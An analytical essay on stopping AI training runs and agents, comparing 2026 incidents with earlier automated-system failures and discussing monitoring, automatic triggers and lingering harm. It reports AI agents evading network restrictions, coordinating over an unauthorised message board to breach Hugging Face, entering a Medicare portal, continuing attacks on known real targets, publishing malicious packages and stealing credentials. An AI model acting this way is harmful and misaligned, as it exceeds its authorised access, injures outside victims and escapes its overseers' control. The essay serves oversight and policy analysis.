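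In August, OpenAI's restrictions went beyond the two-week halt in RL training. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, and it paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the pause could delay the model's release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest RL run restarted on 28 August, and the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Astra went on sale on 3 September. Evidently, a halt in training doesn't have to delay a nearly finished product for long.

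Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a pause. It paused only some reinforcement learning (RL) environments, so training could continue in the others. It also suspended outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review and others a better classifier. In April Anthropic had frozen all changes to its RL environments for about a month so that staff could look for faults without new ones being introduced. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

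OpenAI's September pause was the broadest, and it followed a failure to stop a training run promptly. On 20 September an agent in the run reached an outside service despite the company's network restrictions. Monitoring software raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a person began to review it three minutes after that, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

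This is evidence that training runs are not always easy to stop. OpenAI owned the run, knew about the problem within 20 minutes and had no outside copies to chase. Even so, the delay was five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's own rule allows staff for its most serious alerts, although the September alert may not have been one of those. OpenAI could stop the run because every copy was in one place, and it would have done so much faster if the staff had known that stopping it was their job.

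OpenAI said that it would lift the broader pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its systems further. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It did not resume training the model from the 20 September run. Mediafax reports that OpenAI planned a new run instead, so the company lost at least some of the work that a checkpoint normally preserves.

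### When agents do the laboratory's own work

The $114 million estimate also leaves out the work a developer's own agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the most capable systems as driving research progress inside the leading laboratories. Anthropic says that by April its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that its traditional access controls and monitoring could not handle. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers who work at half speed without their agents. If it stopped the agents for two weeks (ten working days), it would lose 5,000 researcher-days of work, even with every training run continuing.

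Some of those agents may be protecting the company. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending it against other models, and its monitoring already relies on automated investigators. An order to stop all internal AI could therefore shut down the monitors along with the agents they watch. During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to test its defences, so either the pause had an exception for this work or less capable models did it. A stop order for internal use would need an exception for security work, and somebody would have to check that the developer did not stretch it to cover ordinary research.

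None of this makes a stop impossible. OpenAI restricted its most capable models for 11 days and continued to operate. The staff affected also had other useful work. Anthropic asked the staff responsible for its RL environments to test and repair them during the April freeze, and around the same time it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most tasks can wait 11 days, but after three months a laboratory might have no repairs left to make, and managers who have reorganised their departments around agents would have strong reasons to ask for more exceptions.

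### Runs that outsiders do not know about

The companies began all of these pauses voluntarily, and the public knows about them because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic disclosed its February rollback six months later. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone outside the company who relied on OpenAI's public statements would have thought training was still paused.

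Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", tbreak reports, and asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. She has a point, because outsiders could not confirm which runs had stopped. The companies did publish some embarrassing details, including the failed automatic stop in September, which makes their accounts more believable. Independent checks have been limited so far. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reports.

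Company policies offer some protection, but each company decides when to apply its own. In December 2025, 8 of the 12 published policies examined in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) set conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's policies set conditions for halting deployment but not development. Anthropic has since weakened its commitment to pause.

Of the three federal bills, only the FRONTIER Act clearly covers training. A government could use a power to stop training more effectively if it knew which runs were under way. The site of a 100,000-chip run is hard to hide, since it uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity, but a data centre training a model looks much the same from outside as one serving customers. Requiring companies to report each large run before it starts would tell officials where to send an order, at little expense. The report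 would have to name the site and someone with the authority to halt the run, or officials could waste the first hours of an emergency finding this out.

### What a halt across several companies would need

Stopping one company's training run is enough if the run itself is doing the damage, but much less useful if the worry is that somebody will soon build a model too dangerous to exist. OpenAI's pauses did not oblige Google or any Chinese company to stop, and a rival could have used the two weeks to catch up.

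Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, and pacing across the whole field, which needs coordination between companies and governments. It wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable mechanism for field-wide pacing as soon as possible. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company repeated this call when it disclosed its own pause. Having just paused alone, Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its rivals pause too, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

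According to Barnett and colleagues (2025), a coordinated halt would require authorities to know where the advanced chips are, monitor or restrict what the chips are doing, and keep dangerous models and research from spreading to places they cannot inspect. The paper lists 35 measures and rates how ready the technology is for each. Fewer than half have a "high" rating, which means that no technological obstacle remains, and 8 have a "low" rating, which means that nobody has even a working prototype.

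| Measure | Technological readiness |
|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High |
| Locate chips through hardware built into them | Low |
| Monitor or restrict chip use at the data centre | High |
| Monitor or restrict chip use through hardware built into the chips | Low |
| Require companies to report what their models can do | High |
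| Protect model weights from theft | Medium |
| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |

The ratings are preliminary and cover only technology. Inspecting data centres requires no new technology, for example, but inspecting them in both the United States and China would require an agreement that the two governments have not made. Still, the table suggests that a halt could begin with fairly ordinary methods, such as shipping records and visits by inspectors, while the more ambitious hardware is being developed. Barnett and colleagues want governments to start tracking chips internationally soon, because finding them all will become harder as more are sold.

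A rule that banned training but allowed inference would be hard to enforce. In a reinforcement learning run, the chips spend much of their time on inference while the model attempts its tasks, so an inspector could easily mistake the run for heavy customer use. Confirming that the chips are off is much simpler. The paper considers both switching chips off completely and allowing some workloads that inspectors can verify. The second option would preserve more of AI's benefits, but only if the verification worked.

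The paper also proposes halting the production of advanced chips. A few dozen highly specialised factories make them, and rival governments could check for themselves whether those factories were operating. A halt would limit future training runs but would not stop runs on chips that companies already own.

Any long halt would also have to address research, because if researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with fewer chips, runs that once needed a huge data centre may eventually fit in buildings that nobody inspects. Most of the plans in the paper therefore restrict some research as well as hardware, and the possible measures include tracking key researchers. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of the technology for this as high. They also acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. Many people who would accept inspections of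 data centres would object to the monitoring of individual scientists.

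## Earlier automated systems that were not stopped in time

People have been as slow to stop much simpler automated systems as OpenAI was to stop its training run on 20 September 2026. Official investigators, often with the power to demand documents, have examined some of those cases in detail, so the evidence is better than for most AI incidents. In some cases nobody noticed the problem or nobody decided to act. In others the attempt to stop the system went wrong, or the harm continued after the system had stopped.

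### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight updated SMARS on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked the work. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what followed in a settlement, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

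The eighth server still contained an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. The 2012 update reused the signal that had once switched the function on. When the market opened on 1 August, that signal switched it on again, and the eighth server kept trading after it had filled each customer's order. SMARS turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

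Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened at 9:30 am. From about 8:01, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff could see a large position building in one of the firm's accounts. But that account collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell which program was responsible. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

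Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, presumably because they suspected the most recent change. Without the new software, the signal switched on the old function instead, so those servers began making the same mistake as the eighth.

Knight could have stopped the losses by disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges, even before anyone understood the cause. If it had done so after five minutes, it would have lost about $51 million at the average rate, and probably less, because the attempted repair increased the losses in the later minutes. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a malfunctioning system.

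An automatic limit would have acted much faster than any person. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the business, so it had the technology.

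It was also already legally required to have such controls. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

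Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. An AI company could miss a similar gap by assessing its off switches this way. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so it probably added little to Knight's reasons to improve its controls. An inspector who tested SMARS before August 2012 might have done more good.

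Much of this applies to a developer that hosts its own model. Such a developer also updates many servers at once, and its agents can act faster than staff can read their logs. But Knight's software could only trade shares, and the firm could track the danger in dollars from its positions. A general-purpose agent might instead leak documents or give bad medical advice, and a developer would struggle to find one number that measures all of these harms. Limits on spending or on the number of emails sent would catch only some of them.

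### The market crash of 6 May 2010

An automatic limit did work during a sudden fall in American markets two years earlier. That afternoon, one firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program had sold about 35,000 of them, worth $1.9 billion, by 2:45 pm. According to the official findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010), longer-term sellers together sold more than 80,000 contracts over the same minutes, while longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000.

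At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange detected a risk of further cascading price falls and paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. During the pause, the pressure to sell eased and buyers became more willing to trade. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to recover. In a presentation later that month, the SEC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to the pause. Nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the pause, but the timing makes coincidence seem unlikely.

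The pause did not switch off the selling program. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. The exchange could pause trading without identifying the program or asking its owner for help, because it controlled the market where the program traded.

Companies whose services AI agents use could adopt similar limits. For instance, the payment company in the freight example could pause the firm's account after 20 unusual refunds in a minute. This would work no matter who hosted the model, even if the agent ignored instructions to stop. It would not help with harm that doesn't involve the payment company, such as emails containing confidential prices.

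The safeguard at the CME had the same weakness, because it did not cover the other exchanges, where individual shares and funds trade. A second shortage of buyers began there at about 2:45, and some shares briefly sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but many harms from AI can't be undone.

The regulators' advisory committee judged that the CME's pause had worked well. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee also warned that five seconds might be too short if major news were driving prices down. The two regulators published several reports on the crash, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the main findings to 30 September 2010, almost five months later. The pause had not depended on anyone knowing the cause. A pause suits a market particularly well because most traders lose little by waiting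 five seconds, but it could be dangerous in software that controls a moving vehicle.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2015 to 2019

Robodebt would have been easy to switch off, but for years nobody with the authority to end it did so. The Australian government used the scheme to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. It took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to prove it wrong or face a debt.

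Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits in the second half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The averaging method spreads her earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Benefit entitlements depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so an average could not by itself prove a debt.

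A Royal Commission, an inquiry with the power to compel evidence, found in July 2023 that government lawyers had raised doubts about income averaging in late 2014, before ministers approved the scheme. After the government automated the process in 2016, the number of people it contacted rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and complaints soon appeared in the press. From 2017, members of an independent tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, which kept the question out of the higher courts. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that was also unfavourable, and the department never asked for a final version.

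The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, about two months after its Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised that the method was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. The government later refunded the money, but some families told the Royal Commission that relatives had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

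A law requiring an off switch would not have helped, because the government owned the system and could have stopped it at any time. The law needed to take that decision away from the people defending the scheme. For example, it could have automatically suspended new debts once a tribunal found the method unlawful, until a court settled the question. That would probably have ended the harm in 2017. Tribunals would sometimes rule wrongly, so such a rule would also halt some lawful programmes for months.

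Robodebt used simple arithmetic that anyone with the legislation and one person's payslips could check, which makes the delay in stopping it more worrying for AI. An agency that uses a general-purpose model to assess claims may find it harder to establish what went wrong, which would make it easier for reluctant officials to doubt that the system was at fault. If many agencies used the same model, each could also treat the complaints it received as evidence of isolated mistakes.

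### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, 2019

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 quickly switched off the system that was endangering them. Their aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically if the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, a sensor on the left side failed. It measured an angle of 74.5 degrees when the one on the right measured about 15, and MCAS acted on the false reading.

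The times below come from two reports by the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) and *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). A lower stabiliser setting pushes the nose further down, and 4 units is neutral.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser setting |
|---|---|---|
| 5:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds | Falls from 4.6 to 2.1 |
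| 5:40:22 | MCAS activates again, and the captain trims back | 2.3 after the captain's correction |
| 5:40:38 | The crew use the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 5:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 5:41:54 | The first officer says that adjusting the stabiliser by hand isn't working | Between 2.3 and 2.1 |
| 5:43:11 | The crew briefly use electric trim again | Rises from 2.1 to 2.3 |
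| 5:43:20 | MCAS activates for the last time | Falls from 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 5:43:44 | The recording ends | About 1.0 |

The crew cut MCAS off 38 seconds after it first activated. Its third command had no effect, which shows that the switches worked. But either switch also disconnected the electric motor that the pilots used to adjust the stabiliser. The stabiliser was still set well below neutral when they cut the motor off, so they had to turn a wheel by hand to bring it back.

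The aircraft was also flying too fast, with its engines still near take-off power. The French air accident agency, the BEA, concluded that this speed and the poor stabiliser setting made the forces on the controls and wheel unmanageable, according to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023). AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* describes a cockpit recording on which both pilots strain to move the wheel.

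After two and a half minutes, the crew evidently switched the motor back on, since they then used electric trim, which needs the motor. That also reconnected MCAS, and its last command put the aircraft into a dive from which they did not recover. All 157 people on board died.

Investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have done. The Ethiopian report gives MCAS as the only probable cause, Flightradar24 notes, and also faults Boeing for not giving crews procedures for the system. The BEA (2023) agreed about MCAS's role but thought the report should have examined the crew's performance more closely. It pointed to the captain's failure to reduce power and his limited use of electric trim before the cut-out. On either account, the crew needed both a working switch and a way to return the aircraft to level flight. A switch that disabled MCAS but left their own electric trim connected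 would have given them a better chance.

Earlier automated systems are much more comparable to AI that controls a physical process, such as the flow of water through a treatment works, than to a chatbot, which can stop mid-sentence without harming anyone. If the AI has already put the valves in a dangerous position, switching it off leaves them there, and the operators may no longer remember how to move them by hand.

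Regulators also had to decide whether to ground the rest of the fleet. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia because MCAS acted on a faulty reading, most of the world's MAX aircraft kept flying until after the second crash, just over four months later. The grounding then lasted 20 months while Boeing and the regulators made changes. Every aircraft had the same software, so a fault in one was a reason to stop all of them. The same is true of instances of an AI model, but the aircraft were easier to stop because regulators knew which airline had each one and nobody could download more of them.

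### The Cruise robotaxi, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

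Cruise had programmed its cars to leave the traffic lane after some kinds of collision. This was usually sensible, because a stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the accident for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. If the software had classified it correctly, the car would have stayed where it was. One of the car's cameras had a view of the woman's legs, but the software did not detect that she was under the car.

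In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change their software, and told the federal road safety regulator that the cars could try to pull over when they should stay still. Until late October, its other driverless cars had kept carrying passengers despite having the same fault. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and said the company had at first shown it the video only up to the car's initial stop. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Regulators can't decide quickly whether to stop a whole fleet if the company doesn't tell them what happened with the first car.

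Developers often give AI agents similar instructions to tidy up when someone interrupts them, for example by finishing a payment or restoring an earlier version of a file. Following these instructions can do damage if the agent has misunderstood the situation, as the taxi had. The safest response to a stop is often to do nothing further until a person has checked the situation, but there are exceptions, such as a car that has stopped on a railway crossing and needs to move.

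### What would have shortened the harm

All of these systems were easier to stop than a widely used AI model would be. Each did one job, so its owner could have listed in advance most of the ways it might fail. The owners also knew where their systems were running, whether on eight servers or in 950 cars. None of the systems could copy itself or recognise that someone was trying to turn it off, so these cases provide no evidence about a system that resists. They are more useful for studying the people and procedures involved in using a shutdown switch, which an AI company will need as much as Knight did.

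| Case | Step that failed | Harm | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Noticing the warnings, then carrying out the stop | More than $460 million lost in about 45 minutes | An automatic trading limit, or disconnecting SMARS before looking for the fault |
| Crash of 6 May 2010 | None in E-Minis, where the pause was automatic | A sharp fall in prices, which lasted longer in some individual shares | Similar automatic pauses for individual shares |
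| Robodebt | Deciding | At least A$1.76 billion wrongly claimed over about four years | Automatic suspension of new debts after an adverse tribunal ruling |
| Flight 302 | Reaching a safe state | 157 deaths | Less engine power and more nose-up trim before the cut-out, or a switch that disabled only MCAS |
| Cruise | Reaching a safe state | A pedestrian dragged about 20 feet | Keeping the car still until a person had checked the cameras |

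## Harm done before a stop and harm that continues after it

Knight Capital lost its money before anyone stopped the faulty software. The crew of flight 302 switched off the system that endangered them within 38 seconds and still could not save the aircraft. One formula covers both cases:

total harm = (rate of harm × time to stop) + harm that continues afterwards

The harm done before a stop is the average damage per hour multiplied by the hours it takes to stop the system, including the time spent noticing the problem and deciding to act. The harm that continues afterwards includes whatever the system has already set in motion, such as a thief's use of a password it leaked, and any damage the stop itself causes.

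In the freight example, the agent cancels bookings for seven hours and five minutes before the technician stops it. Suppose the cancellations cost the firm $6,000 an hour, and it later pays $20,000 to customers whose goods missed their ships. The total is $62,500. An instant switch would eliminate the five minutes the technician takes to stop the agent, saving $500.

The night staff read the log at six, but only the manager, who arrives at nine, can authorise a stop. If the night staff could stop the agent themselves, it would stop at 6:05 and the firm would save $18,000. Reading the log earlier would save money only if they had that authority.

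A faster switch helps far more when damage builds up quickly and people already know about it. At Knight, each minute saved would have prevented about $10 million in losses. But no switch helps if an agent does all its damage at once, for instance by deleting a customer database in one second. In that case, a useful control must act before the deletion, for example by requiring a person to approve it.

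### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability inside OpenAI, and OpenAI intended them to work separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the records, so they expect some errors remain. The dates below come from their investigation and from OpenAI's technical report.

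| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Security software raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
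| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop running at about 1:30 am |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert and begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the probable attackers |

The attack was over before OpenAI knew about it. The agents coordinating it were among those that stopped running on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped at the same time. Even if OpenAI had used a perfect off switch the moment it recognised the agents as its own on 20 July, Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage.

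Stopping the agents at the end of 10 July would have prevented about 72% of the actions in the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. There were 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The jump on the 11th followed one agent's report that it had found a way in. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the share of active agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. When agents share what they find, the rate of harm can multiply within hours, so an early stop can prevent much more harm than the average rate suggests.

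Actions are a poor measure of damage, though. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira concluded the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mostly mapping what it could do. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. But they also downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a group of servers, which Hugging Face then had to clean up.

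OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Staff first saw the message board 46 days before the break-in, but as late as 6 July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about it or did not grasp its importance. On 27 June, responders traced the suspicious activity to the right test but let it run, a failure to decide that better detection alone would not have fixed.

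### Breaches that came to light months later

On 18 June, an internal OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Staff had asked it to research medical spending. It viewed non-public material, including aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

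OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing past agent activity, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The company said it had spent the 30 days since the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reports.

Its warning was an email to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw it about 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government released on 23 November. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an Australian inquiry will also examine why the government's own systems missed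 the breach.

The agent had presumably finished its task by August, so there was nothing left to switch off. But the flaw in the portal was still there, and somebody else could have used it. OpenAI could, with very little effort, have sent a short warning in August and the evidence later.

Anthropic found its own cases because OpenAI had disclosed the July attack. On 23 July it began checking 141,006 past test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says that the two victims it could reach had noticed nothing.

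In the most serious of these cases, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real company data. It recognised that the company was real and continued anyway. A newer, unreleased model ended its attack after concluding that its target was real, although Anthropic says it should have stopped sooner. A model that stops itself doesn't need a monitor or a switch, but three incidents are far too few to show that newer models will reliably stop themselves.

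| Incident | Access began | Developer discovered it | Developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, after 9 days | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August, after 54 days | 10 September, 30 days later |
| Anthropic's tests | April, in the earliest case | 23–24 July, after at least 84 days in that case | 27 July, 3 or 4 days later |

### Why monitoring sets the value of a switch

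OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents. In June, Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 from at least one customer less than five hours after the government's letter arrived. If OpenAI had also needed five hours to stop its agents after identifying them, an instant shutdown switch would have cut the total time to identify and stop them by about 2%. In the Medicare case, the reduction would have been under 0.5%.

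The two figures measure different things, because Anthropic's was counted from the government's order to stop. OpenAI took nine days to learn that it had a problem at Hugging Face, and it might have taken longer without Hugging Face's help. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and heard that it had already cancelled them because of the attack. A shutdown mandate that required only a switch would not have shortened this delay.

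Suppose a developer's agents cause ten incidents a year, and each would do $1 million of damage at a steady rate over ten hours. If monitoring catches two of them after an hour, a perfect switch can prevent at most $1.8 million of the $10 million. If monitoring catches eight, the same switch can prevent $7.2 million. A developer with weak monitoring would probably gain more from improving it than from making the switch faster.

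Since the attack, OpenAI has expanded the software that reads its models' written reasoning and actions. It says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this claim already knowing what to look for, and its staff had let the test continue after receiving a correct alert on 27 June.

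Even slow monitoring has some value if the developer keeps good records. Anthropic found its six runs by searching old logs, and the victims could then repair their systems. A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence of an April breach before anybody looked for it in July.

### When a stop has to be automatic

An automatic trigger is necessary when an agent can do unacceptable damage before a person is likely to respond. On 19 July, agents in another OpenAI test were attacking the company's own research systems. Its security software raised an alert at 12:03 pm UTC, which was 5:03 am on a Sunday in San Francisco. Staff began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes later. By then, agents had read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, and had taken control of some of OpenAI's cloud machines. An automatic pause of those tests would probably have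 stopped the agents from reading the secrets, because they did so more than two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for serious alerts still depends on staff responding. The company is building a system that would end a test if they don't respond. That would remove the worst delays, but half an hour is a long time for agents that can share a discovery with hundreds of others.

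False alarms are the main objection, and a serious one because dangerous runs are so rare. Anthropic found six breaches in 141,006 runs. Software that caught all six but wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand would have raised about 147 alarms, only 4% of them real. If each alarm took half an hour to check, one person could check them all in about two weeks. OpenAI's review in August covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age. At the same error rate, one billion runs would produce a million false alarms, which would take half a million hours to check.

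An automatic pause is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that an alarm is real, B is the harm that pausing immediately prevents compared with waiting for a person, and C is the cost of a needless pause. Take p as 4% and B as $50,000. The left side is then $2,000 per alarm. If a needless pause wastes $100 of work on one test, the right side is only $96 and the pause should be automatic. If each alarm shut down a service at a cost of $1 million, the right side would be $960,000. Most automatic triggers should therefore pause as little as possible, while a person decides about anything larger.

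Even the million-dollar shutdown would be worthwhile if the possible harm were extreme enough. With the same 4% chance that an alarm is real, the shutdown would have to prevent more than $24 million of damage. A developer would still need to reduce false alarms, because staff who deal with 24 for every real one will be tempted to turn off the trigger.

Looking for several signs at once can reduce false alarms. Hugging Face detected the July attack by using AI to sort its security alerts and then connecting the ones that mattered, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But the attackers spread through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its procedures so that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day.

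A third party can detect and stop an AI's harmful action even when the developer has noticed nothing. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers download code. PyPI's own security system removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic learned of the incident only in its July review.

### What remains after the system stops

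PyPI removed the package quickly, but it had already run on 15 systems, including one at a security company that downloads new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained some of that company's passwords and used them to reach more of its systems. Taking the package offline prevented new downloads but did not remove it from machines that already had it or cancel the stolen passwords.

Stopping the model would have had the same limits. The table lists what can outlast a stop and who would have to deal with it.

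| What remains | Who can deal with it | In the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Released code | The site that distributes it, and everyone who has run it | A malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| Stolen passwords and keys | Whoever issued them | Hugging Face replaced the affected ones |
| Stolen data | Nobody, once others have copied it | Agents took private code from Hugging Face |
| Programs running elsewhere | The owner of each machine | Agents used another company's cloud environment to attack Hugging Face |
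| Completed transactions | The other party, a bank or a court | None reported |
| Published knowledge | Nobody, once people have read it | None reported outside the developers |
| Copies of the model | The host of each copy | None reported outside the developers |

Stolen passwords are among the easiest of these to deal with, because an owner who knows about the theft can replace them in minutes. The victims of Anthropic's tests did not know, so anything Claude took in April could have remained usable until the company contacted them on 27 July. A developer that stops an agent should tell likely victims at once, even before it fully understands what happened.

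Shutting down an AI agent does not stop the harm from dangerous information it has already published. If an agent posts working instructions for attacking a common type of router, the developer can delete the agent and the post, but people who read the post will still know how to carry out the attack. The only remaining remedy is to repair the routers, which may take years. An earlier shutdown would help only if it happened before the agent posted the instructions.

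OpenAI's clean-up gives some idea of the work involved. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff ended six programs agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. The company then rebuilt much of the affected system. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they shut down a version they had missed.

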